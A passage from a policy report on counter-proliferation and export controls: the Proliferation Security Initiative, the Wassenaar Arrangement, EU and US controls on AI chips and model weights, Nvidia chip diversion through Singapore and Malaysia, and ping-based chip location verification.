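The voyage of the Kang Nam 1 in the summer of 2009 is much harder to interpret. The freighter was heading for Myanmar, and the United States suspected that it carried cargo banned by the Security Council. About a month earlier, North Korea had tested a nuclear device, and the Council had responded with Resolution 1874. Under the resolution, a flag state that refuses an inspection on the high seas is supposed to send its ship to a suitable port. But the Council did not authorise force. According to Valencia's *Interdiction*, if the ship refused both the inspection and the diversion to port, a navy could legally only report it to the Council's sanctions committee.

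An American destroyer followed the Kang Nam 1 without boarding it, and at least three ports refused it entry. The ship then turned round and went home. The head of the US Navy credited the resolution. Others suspected that an American envoy had persuaded Malaysia to block payment for the cargo through a Malaysian bank, and that Myanmar had then sent the ship away. A third theory was that North Korea had sent it as bait to embarrass the United States. Hong Kong had detained the same ship in 2006 and found no cargo, which gives the bait theory some support. Nobody inspected the ship in 2009, so there may have been nothing to interdict.

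Two searches that summer and autumn produced little. In August India detained another North Korean ship, the Mu San, and said it was carrying equipment for a reactor in Myanmar. Inspectors found nothing illegal. In September South Korea seized four North Korean containers from a Panamanian-registered freighter in Busan. The containers allegedly held items related to chemical weapons for Syria, but other reports said that officials had found nothing in particular.

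### The initiative since 2023

The number of states that formally endorse PSI has kept growing. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 entries, including the Holy See. Many of the latest additions are African. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology of PSI, 13 participants met 22 African countries that had not endorsed the principles in Marrakesh in early 2024, and five of the 22 announced that they would. Madagascar followed in March. Guinea-Bissau, Nigeria and Tonga appear in the November 2024 list but not in an earlier copy.

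In 2009 Joseph named the eight countries he thought most important to add to the initiative: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Only Malaysia is on the 2024 list. Russia, which joined in 2004 and once belonged to the experts' group, is also missing.

Participants also still train together. Seventy countries attended the twentieth anniversary meeting on Jeju Island in South Korea in 2023, and alongside it they held an exercise, Eastern Endeavor 23, that included a ship-boarding demonstration (Davenport 2023, *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*). The Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists regional meetings in the following two years for Southeast Asia, the Americas, the Balkans, and the Nordic and Baltic countries, as well as a 2025 exercise in France called Golden Isles. This is a respectable programme for an initiative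 without a budget, but it is not evidence of interdictions.

In the most recent collective step, on 2 October 2026, the United States and other participants promised closer intelligence sharing, faster procedures for passing on information, and interdiction measures against Iranian procurement and exports, including drones. The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran* reports that they also backed the current American sanctions campaign. Fifty-six states signed the joint statement, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026). That is slightly less than half of the endorsers on the 2024 list.

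The occasion was the first anniversary of the return of six Security Council resolutions on Iran, after France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback, a procedure for restoring old sanctions. The six include Resolutions 1696 and 1737, the legal grounds for stopping the steel plates and the rocket fuel ingredient. PSI's contribution to their enforcement will be even harder to identify than before, because when the participants signed, the United States had been at war with Iran for six months and its navy was already stopping ships.

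### Knowledge, reach, law, will and effect

Of the five conditions for a successful interdiction, knowledge of the transfer has the best evidence behind it. Tips that came at least partly from the United States preceded the BBC China diversion, the licence refusal for the coolers and the cancelled Syrian flight. Much of the initiative therefore depends on one country's intelligence being right, which is a weakness. In 1993, a decade before PSI, the United States alleged that the Chinese ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia over China's protests and found none. Valencia expects that some governments will not act on thin American evidence, and Washington will not trust every participant with better evidence.

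PSI has also shown that governments can stop goods in ports, in their own airspace and through export licensing. By 2009, though, smugglers had begun to plan around it. According to Joseph's interviews, they avoided participants' ports and waters, made sure their ships flew a proper flag, and sent their most sensitive cargoes by air, where officials have only hours to react. None of the interdictions that officials have publicly described involved an intangible transfer. At Jeju, participants listed such transfers among the new challenges they would address.

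The legal authority in the disclosed cases came from national law and the Security Council, as PSI's founders intended. Joseph cites Singapore as a participant that has strengthened its national law. But authority from the Council lasts only as long as its members agree on it, and it rarely includes permission to use force. The Council has passed no comparable resolutions on AI chips.

Whether a state has endorsed PSI is a poor guide to whether it will act. India has never endorsed it, but in August 2008, at the request of the United States, it blocked a North Korean plane from delivering cargo to Iran. Thailand seized a large shipment of North Korean arms at a Bangkok airport in December 2009, nearly three years before it endorsed the principles. Germany, a founder, diverted the BBC China but did not stop the crane on the Hual Africa, perhaps because it had no legal ground for holding an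 ordinary crane. The German official's account of October 2003 is evidence that endorsement can help a willing state act faster, but almost nothing in the public record suggests that it has made an unwilling state act.

The evidence for lasting effect is the thinnest. The BBC China seizure had consequences for years, because it exposed the supplier as well as the shipment and the buyer soon gave up the whole programme. In the five disclosed cases, no one has revealed whether Iran or Syria bought the goods elsewhere. Iran went on building missiles, and in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023), PSI participants described Iran's stock of ballistic missiles as the largest in the Middle East. Interdictions may have slowed Iran's programme, as Joseph claimed in 2008, but twenty years of them did not keep Iran from getting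 the missiles.

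## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the limits of consensus

No Security Council resolution covers AI chips, so a customs officer who finds a crate of them has to check the national control list. On Western lists, most entries for conventional arms and many for dual-use goods come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on what should need an export licence.

### Common lists, national decisions

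Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in 1996, according to *General Debate Statement* (2026) by György Molnár, its head of secretariat. The members now include the United States, nearly all of the European Union, Japan, India, South Africa, Ukraine and Russia. They maintain a munitions list with 22 categories and a separate list of dual-use goods and technologies. Each government writes the entries into its own law and decides on its own exporters' licence applications. The Arrangement is not based on a treaty. Unlike PSI, it has a small secretariat, in Vienna, but no one there can stop a shipment or overrule a licence.

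Members tell one another about some of their decisions, but they can approve sales that other members have refused. According to the Arms Control Association, a member that approves a sale "essentially identical" to one that another member refused in the past three years is expected to notify the secretariat within 60 days. If Germany refused a sale of precision machine tools, the buyer could try another member, and Germany might learn of the sale only after the machines had arrived.

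The members meet in a plenary, usually once a year in December, and take every decision by consensus, so one state can block any proposal. An Experts Group prepares the changes to the lists, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

Several places that matter for AI chips are outside the Arrangement, including China, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. Some non-members copy the Arrangement's lists anyway. Molnár calls the lists a public good, and the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. But a state that copies the lists voluntarily can leave out any item it does not want to control.

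### CoCom's veto

The Arrangement's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was even less formal. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding among Japan, Australia and the NATO allies except Iceland. Yet each member could veto another's sale of a controlled item to the Soviet bloc, a power that Wassenaar's members lack. The United States used this veto most often. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for exports of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, according to the US National Academies.

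CoCom made decisions by unanimity, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does, but one objection in CoCom blocked an export, while one objection in Wassenaar blocks a control. The difference comes from the membership more than from the legal form. CoCom's members shared an adversary outside the group. When they dissolved the committee in 1994, they wanted a successor that Russia could join, and such a group would not give each member a veto over the others' trade.

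CoCom's veto worked only on sales the other members knew about. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. It had described them to the Japanese authorities as simpler models. Japan's partners found out after the machines were in use.

### From the plenary to national law

A member proposes a change to the lists. The Experts Group debates the technical thresholds, and the plenary adopts the text if no member objects. Each government then has to put the change into its own law.

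Ceramic composites, used in parts that must withstand great heat, are a recent example. On 4 December 2025 the plenary chair announced that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had updated several entries, including the one for these composites (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). On 14 September 2026 the European Commission added composites reinforced with mullite, a heat-resistant mineral, to its draft of the EU's dual-use list (*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This is almost certainly the same change. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The new list appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November and took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB.

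Although no state blocked the change, European exporters did not need a licence until 351 days after the plenary. Nvidia now brings out a new generation of AI chips about once a year.

### What Russia blocks

Consensus has been much harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In a memorandum on the 2025 update of the EU list, the European Commission (2025) said that the international groups had adopted only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, reports that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions. The members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders know about Russia's objections mainly from the governments that wanted the controls.

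Many of the blocked items are those a government worried about AI would most want to add to the control list. They include chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits and quantum technology, according to a European Parliament briefing that WorldECR described in *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Russia has a reason to object, since Western countries restrict its access to such goods.

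Members can still make some changes despite the veto. At the December 2025 plenary, they agreed to update or clarify entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, and parachutes and paragliders. They also dropped controls on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. These changes are worthwhile, but the chair did not mention AI chips. The next plenary, which will also mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

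### Lists without Russia

Governments that wanted the blocked controls started adopting them on their own. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among those that did so in the two years before the EU acted. They could match one another's entries because they had already discussed the technical drafts in Vienna.

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items without waiting for Wassenaar. It also rewarded countries with similar controls by creating a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. This lets companies send these items without an American licence to countries that, in the bureau's judgement, have adopted equivalent controls, including Japan and the United Kingdom. This is a sensible way to hold an informal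 coalition together, because a country that drops its controls also loses easier trade. However, the exception did not cover AI chips, which the bureau controls under separate rules.

US pressure also played a part. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. In October 2023, after the Netherlands had already cooperated with the United States on restricting sales to China, Washington extended its own controls to two older types of machine that only ASML makes. The Commission concluded that without a common European voice, individual member states were exposed to such pressure.

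National lists also create gaps inside the EU's single market. Goods move freely between member states, so a dealer can buy an item in a country that controls it, take it to one that does not, and export it from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". EU law partly addresses the problem by allowing, but not requiring, member states to demand a licence for items on another member's national list. The Commission published a compilation of those lists in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

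The EU responded by putting the blocked items on its common list, although the Commission says it has no authority to create uniform controls independently of the international groups, except on cyber-surveillance. It got round this limit by relying on the wording of the law, which lets the Commission amend the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" those groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", but the Arrangement as a whole had not agreed to them. The Commission adopted the new list in September, and it took effect on 15 November. It also binds Cyprus, the one EU state outside the Arrangement. According to Hogan Lovells's *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), this was the first time that the common list included emerging technologies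 on which the international groups had not agreed. The codes for these items contain numbers in the 500s.

One of those codes covers AI chips. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) requires an export licence for integrated circuits with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. The EU and the United States calculate this score the same way. An H200 is far above the threshold. Nvidia's older A100, which does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,992, above the American threshold of 4,800 but below the European one.

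The drafters seem to have worked from the American text. Their example of a chip that reaches 6,000 performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but 300 times 16 is 4,800. The mistake is harmless because the threshold itself is clear. The Commission later widened the range of chips on the list in the update that took effect in November 2026.

The 2025 list also covers computers that contain such chips, so a European company would now need a licence to export the hundred servers in the hypothetical shipment. If the servers were only passing through Rotterdam, an officer there would have weaker legal grounds to stop them. EU law lets a member state prohibit the transit of listed goods if they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, but a shell company would not disclose such a use.

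### Wassenaar minus one

If Russia is the obstacle, the other 41 members could try to continue without it, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one". American and European officials discussed this at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

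Expelling Russia would itself require consensus. Russia will not vote for its own removal, because membership gives it international standing and a veto over proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. To exclude it, the other members would have to leave and found a new group, or meet separately and keep the old one in name only.

It's also doubtful that all 41 would join. India, South Africa, Türkiye and Mexico have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, and they would have to choose sides to gain a list they can already copy. A smaller group of Western states and their closest partners could agree more quickly, but it would look much more like CoCom, and governments outside it would have less reason to treat its lists as a neutral standard. SIPRI notes that no one made a significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing groups, which suggests that many states still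 value them. It also found that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated that year because US policy changed, so the United States may no longer provide the sponsorship a new group would need.

The matching national lists already do much of what "minus one" was meant to do, but without a plenary or a rule for settling disagreements. If the Netherlands and Japan interpret an entry differently, nothing obliges them to resolve the difference.

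### Do the lists cover model weights?

Chips fit the lists fairly easily, because a drafter can set a threshold and an exporter can check a chip's data sheet against it. Model weights are harder to classify. In a paper for SIPRI, export control researcher Kolja Brockmann explains that AI models may fall under the lists as software or as technology, that both categories are open to interpretation, and that many states have not settled how to apply them.

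Controlling model weights as software is difficult because of how software is defined. On the EU's list, which follows Wassenaar's wording here, software is a collection of programs, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process". A file of weights contains numbers, and the instructions are in the code that loads and multiplies them, much of which is public. An authority could reasonably treat the weights and the code as one product, but it would have to justify doing so.

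To be controlled, software must either appear on the list by name or be "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. The EU list defines dozens of terms but not "specially designed", and Brockmann reports that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others. A model trained solely to design turbine blades for a listed engine has a good chance of meeting the test, but a general-purpose model almost certainly does not, even if it gives better advice on turbine blades.

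A model's weights are not controlled just because the model runs on controlled chips. The EU entry on software for AI computers covers software for developing or producing them, but not for using them. So software for designing the next Nvidia processor might need a licence, while the weights of a leading model that runs on the processor would not.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's technology controls are hard to apply to model weights. The Arrangement defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, including technical data such as "models, formulae, algorithms, tables". Brockmann thinks this could conceivably include trained models, although the drafters listed "models" between "diagrams" and "formulae", so they presumably meant engineering models. Only "required" technology needs a licence, which means the portion "peculiarly responsible"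 for achieving the controlled performance. A general-purpose model is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of any particular missile or laser, and a server can operate without model weights.

Even weights that met one of these tests would escape control once they were public. The lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. An open-weight model that anyone may pass on fits this description well, though some developers attach licence conditions that make it less certain. The exemption doesn't settle whether a developer needs permission to publish the weights initially. In 2012 the Dutch government treated publication as an export and made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain a licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread between mammals.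 A government could take the same view of publishing a model's weights, but only if the model were on a control list.

Governments can still use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items bound for certain uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls could cover any set of model weights, but only if the authority or the exporter knows what the recipient intends to do with them.

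Most general-purpose weights therefore fall outside the common lists. The United States reached much the same conclusion in January 2025, when it created a separate entry for the weights of advanced closed models without going through Wassenaar. Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance on how they interpret the criteria, add entries for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and widen their controls on military end use. These measures would help control narrow models built for military or police customers, but they would do much less to control general-purpose models, which are useful to armies for the same reasons they are useful to everyone else.

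### Intrusion software and the cloud

Wassenaar members have tried once before to control a dangerous kind of software. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, they agreed on controls for "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract data or run someone else's instructions. The controls apply to the systems and software that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They do not apply to the intrusion software itself. If they did, someone who travelled abroad with an infected phone might be exporting without a licence.

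Security researchers were alarmed, because people who fix flaws exchange much the same information as people who exploit them. When the United States proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences to continue its ordinary security work. The United States withdrew the proposal and returned to negotiations in Vienna. In 2017 members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The American rules took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

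The controls applied in Europe from the end of 2014, with mixed results. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. Greece later admitted that it had licensed the sale of Predator, another spyware product, to Madagascar. Both governments were applying the same entry, and no other member could overrule the Greek decision.

The intrusion entries are the closest thing on the common lists to a control on dangerous AI models. If a developer fine-tuned a model specifically to produce intrusion software, and an authority accepted that the model itself counted as software, it would need a licence. The coding agent used in the 2025 attacks on some thirty organisations would not be covered, because Anthropic built it for programmers in general.

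The lists also leave open whether giving someone remote access to software counts as an export. American officials have held since 2009 that letting a foreign customer run software on a provider's computers does not in itself export the software. EU law defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union, and national authorities differ on whether this covers a customer who can use a program remotely but cannot download it. Customers normally use closed-weight models this way, so Wassenaar's members could agree on every item in the lists and still disagree about whether providing access to such a model is an export.

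Britain and France have tried to supplement the Arrangement's intrusion controls with the Pall Mall Process, a separate, informal effort they launched in February 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. It includes technology companies and civil society groups as well as states, and it does not need Russia's agreement. In April 2025 more than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice that calls on them to regulate the companies that sell such tools and supervise their own agencies' use of them.

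The code covers how governments behave as buyers, which export lists do not. A state can hurt a company with a record of abuse by refusing to buy from it, without having to identify any shipments. But the code is not binding, and some sellers are in countries that do not support the process. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, did not sign the founding declaration.

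## Nvidia chips diverted through Southeast Asia

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and until November 2026 most companies there could buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. The main exception was for companies with headquarters in China. Whether a buyer needed a licence therefore depended largely on where its headquarters really were, which can be hard to establish, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing firm in Singapore.

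### A Singapore company on paper

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to block sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, in November, Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who controlled Megaspeed, transferred her ownership of the company to Swiftdata, a Singapore-registered firm, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that Swiftdata was newly incorporated and that Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, enough for about two dozen H200 servers at the prices its Malaysian subsidiary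 later agreed to pay.

The money came largely from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed. The entries total about $13.3 billion, which is not a sales figure because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 processors, or roughly 52,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. It also ordered 249 units of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation at more than $3 million each.

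Speedmatrix placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. American rules did not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence. It could then ship them to Megaspeed without one, because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

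In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, but the list did not bind Nvidia's customers. The largest order in the records, $804 million for the Blackwell units, went to Aivres and is dated July 2025. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled.

### What is proved, charged and alleged

The public argument about Megaspeed mixes several accusations. One is that the company was a Chinese front, which would mean its suppliers needed licences from the start. Another is that some of its servers went on from Malaysia to China. Nobody has proved either in court, and Megaspeed denies breaking the rules.

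There is much better evidence that a Chinese company rented Megaspeed's computing power. One record describes a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres. The match suggests that Speedmatrix bought the servers for Alibaba to use over the network, although the published figures don't prove it. Such a rental was legal at the time if the sale of the chips was. If these servers are still in Malaysia, Alibaba got to use them without any smuggling.

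On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed, Swiftdata and four related firms on its Entity List. US companies now need a licence to deal with them, which the department will probably refuse (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said it would seek legal remedies.

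Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports. Much of the hearing concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

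Huang's denial is weak evidence. He also argued that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold chips to, and he would not tell senators how many had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire considers that number the most important fact the hearings could have established.

Prosecutors have taken other cases further. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party summarised the American cases in a 2026 report. The Singaporean row also draws on the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

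| Case | Goods | Alleged or admitted method | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, United States, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly exported to China | Workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters" | One guilty plea; two other people charged |
| ALX Solutions, United States, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | At least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, with payments from Hong Kong and China | Two people charged |
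| Super Micro, United States, March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors | A co-founder and two associates indicted |
| Server fraud, Singapore, since February 2025 | Servers, including 917 in the latest charges | False statements in buying the servers | Five people and four companies charged |

The guilty plea is the best established of these results. The Super Micro case is the most important for judging the scale of the trade, because the alleged sum is more than fifteen times the sum in Gatekeeper.

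### How many chips

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The total also exceeds what China could make itself at the time. US officials estimated that Huawei, the main domestic alternative, could produce no more than about 200,000 chips in 2025.

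No one has counted the smuggled chips, but indictments and investigative reporting have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used these reports to build statistical models of the total. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have uncovered half of the trade, the true total is twice what they have found, but if they have uncovered a tenth, it is ten times what they have found. The CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

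The known cases make a six-figure total plausible. Speedmatrix agreed to pay roughly $240,000 for an H200 server. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would buy about 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips, and the $3 billion gap that Juniewicz found in trade data between Malaysia and China would buy almost 100,000 chips, though some of the same shipments may be in both figures. A total of 450,000 would require a good deal of undetected smuggling, but not an absurd amount.

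These figures exclude chips that Chinese firms use abroad and chips sold legally to China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through the provider Aolani Cloud. After Washington made H200 export licences possible in January 2026, Beijing approved purchases that could bring in more than 400,000 chips, nearly as many as smugglers are thought to have delivered in two years.

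### Why officials can stop chips, and why they miss them

AI chips are easier to interdict than most contraband. Most of those sold outside the United States are American designs, and China cannot yet make enough equivalents, so a buyer who loses a shipment has few other suppliers. Seizing one pallet of servers can also cost a smuggler more than a million dollars.

The chips are also hard to hide once they are running. A server with eight H200s draws around ten kilowatts, so the 6,500 servers that Speedmatrix ordered would need some 65 megawatts before cooling. The records show that Speedmatrix's group agreed to lease 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia for seven years at $897 million. Parts fail in large clusters, and an owner who cannot explain where a server came from will have trouble getting it repaired under warranty. American officials claim to know where some of the chips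 in China are, though customs officers in friendly countries can no longer reach them. One official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had probably gathered its banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

The best opportunity to stop a chip comes earlier, when its sale looks like ordinary trade. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that AI chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and could be diverted at each sale. The first sale may be lawful and the seller honest. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, so American officers may never handle them.

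Smugglers also use shell companies and false papers. In one American case, the accused allegedly used a Tampa real-estate company to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with $3.89 million in transfers from China. A customs officer who opened a Gatekeeper carton labelled "adapters" might have noticed a problem, but one who checked the Megaspeed servers in Singapore would have found papers for Malaysia, where the servers did go.

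### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says no other country had asked them to. That month police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier in Singapore to get around one can be a crime there.

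That approach requires proof that the buyer lied. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Police could not find that out from declarations made in Singapore, so they needed records from the countries where the servers began and ended their journeys, and from Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case. Super Micro gave limited cooperation. Police and prosecutors raised this with the United States in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since September, with little result.

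American officials had been just as slow to share what they knew. The United States opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, but Singapore learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security made a voluntary check there. That day Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence involving the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. Weeks later, American prosecutors indicted Super Micro's co-founder. American officials may have withheld information from Singapore to protect that case, but no official has said so.

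The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

Malaysia took a more direct route in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. This gives its officers a legal ground to hold a crate of servers bound for China, a ground that the port state in the hypothetical shipment might have lacked. The officers still need to identify which crates contain the chips.

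### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department announced much broader restrictions on 16 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Businesses with sales under way have 90 days to get licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion framework of January 2025.

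A supplier to a company like Megaspeed must now apply for a licence even if the company has a newly formed owner in Singapore, and officials can ask who is paying when they review the application. Aivres could still buy chips in California, but it would need a licence to ship them to Malaysia.

The rule's separate licence requirement for remote access starts at 12 million points. One of Apex's agreements with Megaspeed was for 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Even if that figure counts only 4-bit operations, the agreement was about fifteen times the threshold. Data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers.

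The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exemption looks hard to police because a company like ByteDance has a legitimate need for such systems, and the provider renting out the chips would have to know whether they were being used to rank videos or to train a new model.

The bureau also put pressure on the host countries. It will watch for states that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls.

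### Bills before Congress

On 5 December McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures on export controls by the end of the year. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, making it harder for a president to relax them. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, making it harder for China to make its own chips. Neither would do much about chips that are sold lawfully in Malaysia and later diverted.

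Other bills address that problem more directly. The STOP Shells Act would extend controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control cloud access as it controls exports, whereas the November rule has to work through licences for the chips. The Chip Security Act, still a proposal in late October, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms that can detect diversion. Its most discussed requirement is location verification.

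### How location verification works

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares ways to locate a chip. An acceptable method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message, met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and mailing in chips all failed on security.

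The ping-based method works in five steps:

1. A central authority records where each chip is supposed to be and sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known locations.
2. A landmark sends a message to the chip, which returns an answer that no other device could give, for example one signed with a secret key in its hardware.
3. The landmark measures the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the answer takes.
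4. Other landmarks repeat the measurement, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.
5. If the result does not confirm the recorded location, the authority has a lead and can send an inspector.

If a landmark in Singapore tests a server across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, and gets an answer in two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler could delay the answer from a chip there, but could not make it arrive in less than 17 milliseconds, however good the connection.

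A late response does not prove that a chip is far away. A response after 30 milliseconds could come from a server in Shenzhen, but also from one in Johor on a slow network. A chip that does not respond at all may be in China, broken or switched off. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another machine in Johor could respond in its place.

The researchers compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They recommend that companies first try their own methods, that one entity then take responsibility for knowing where every chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers. They expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost they call "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling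 the system would deter.

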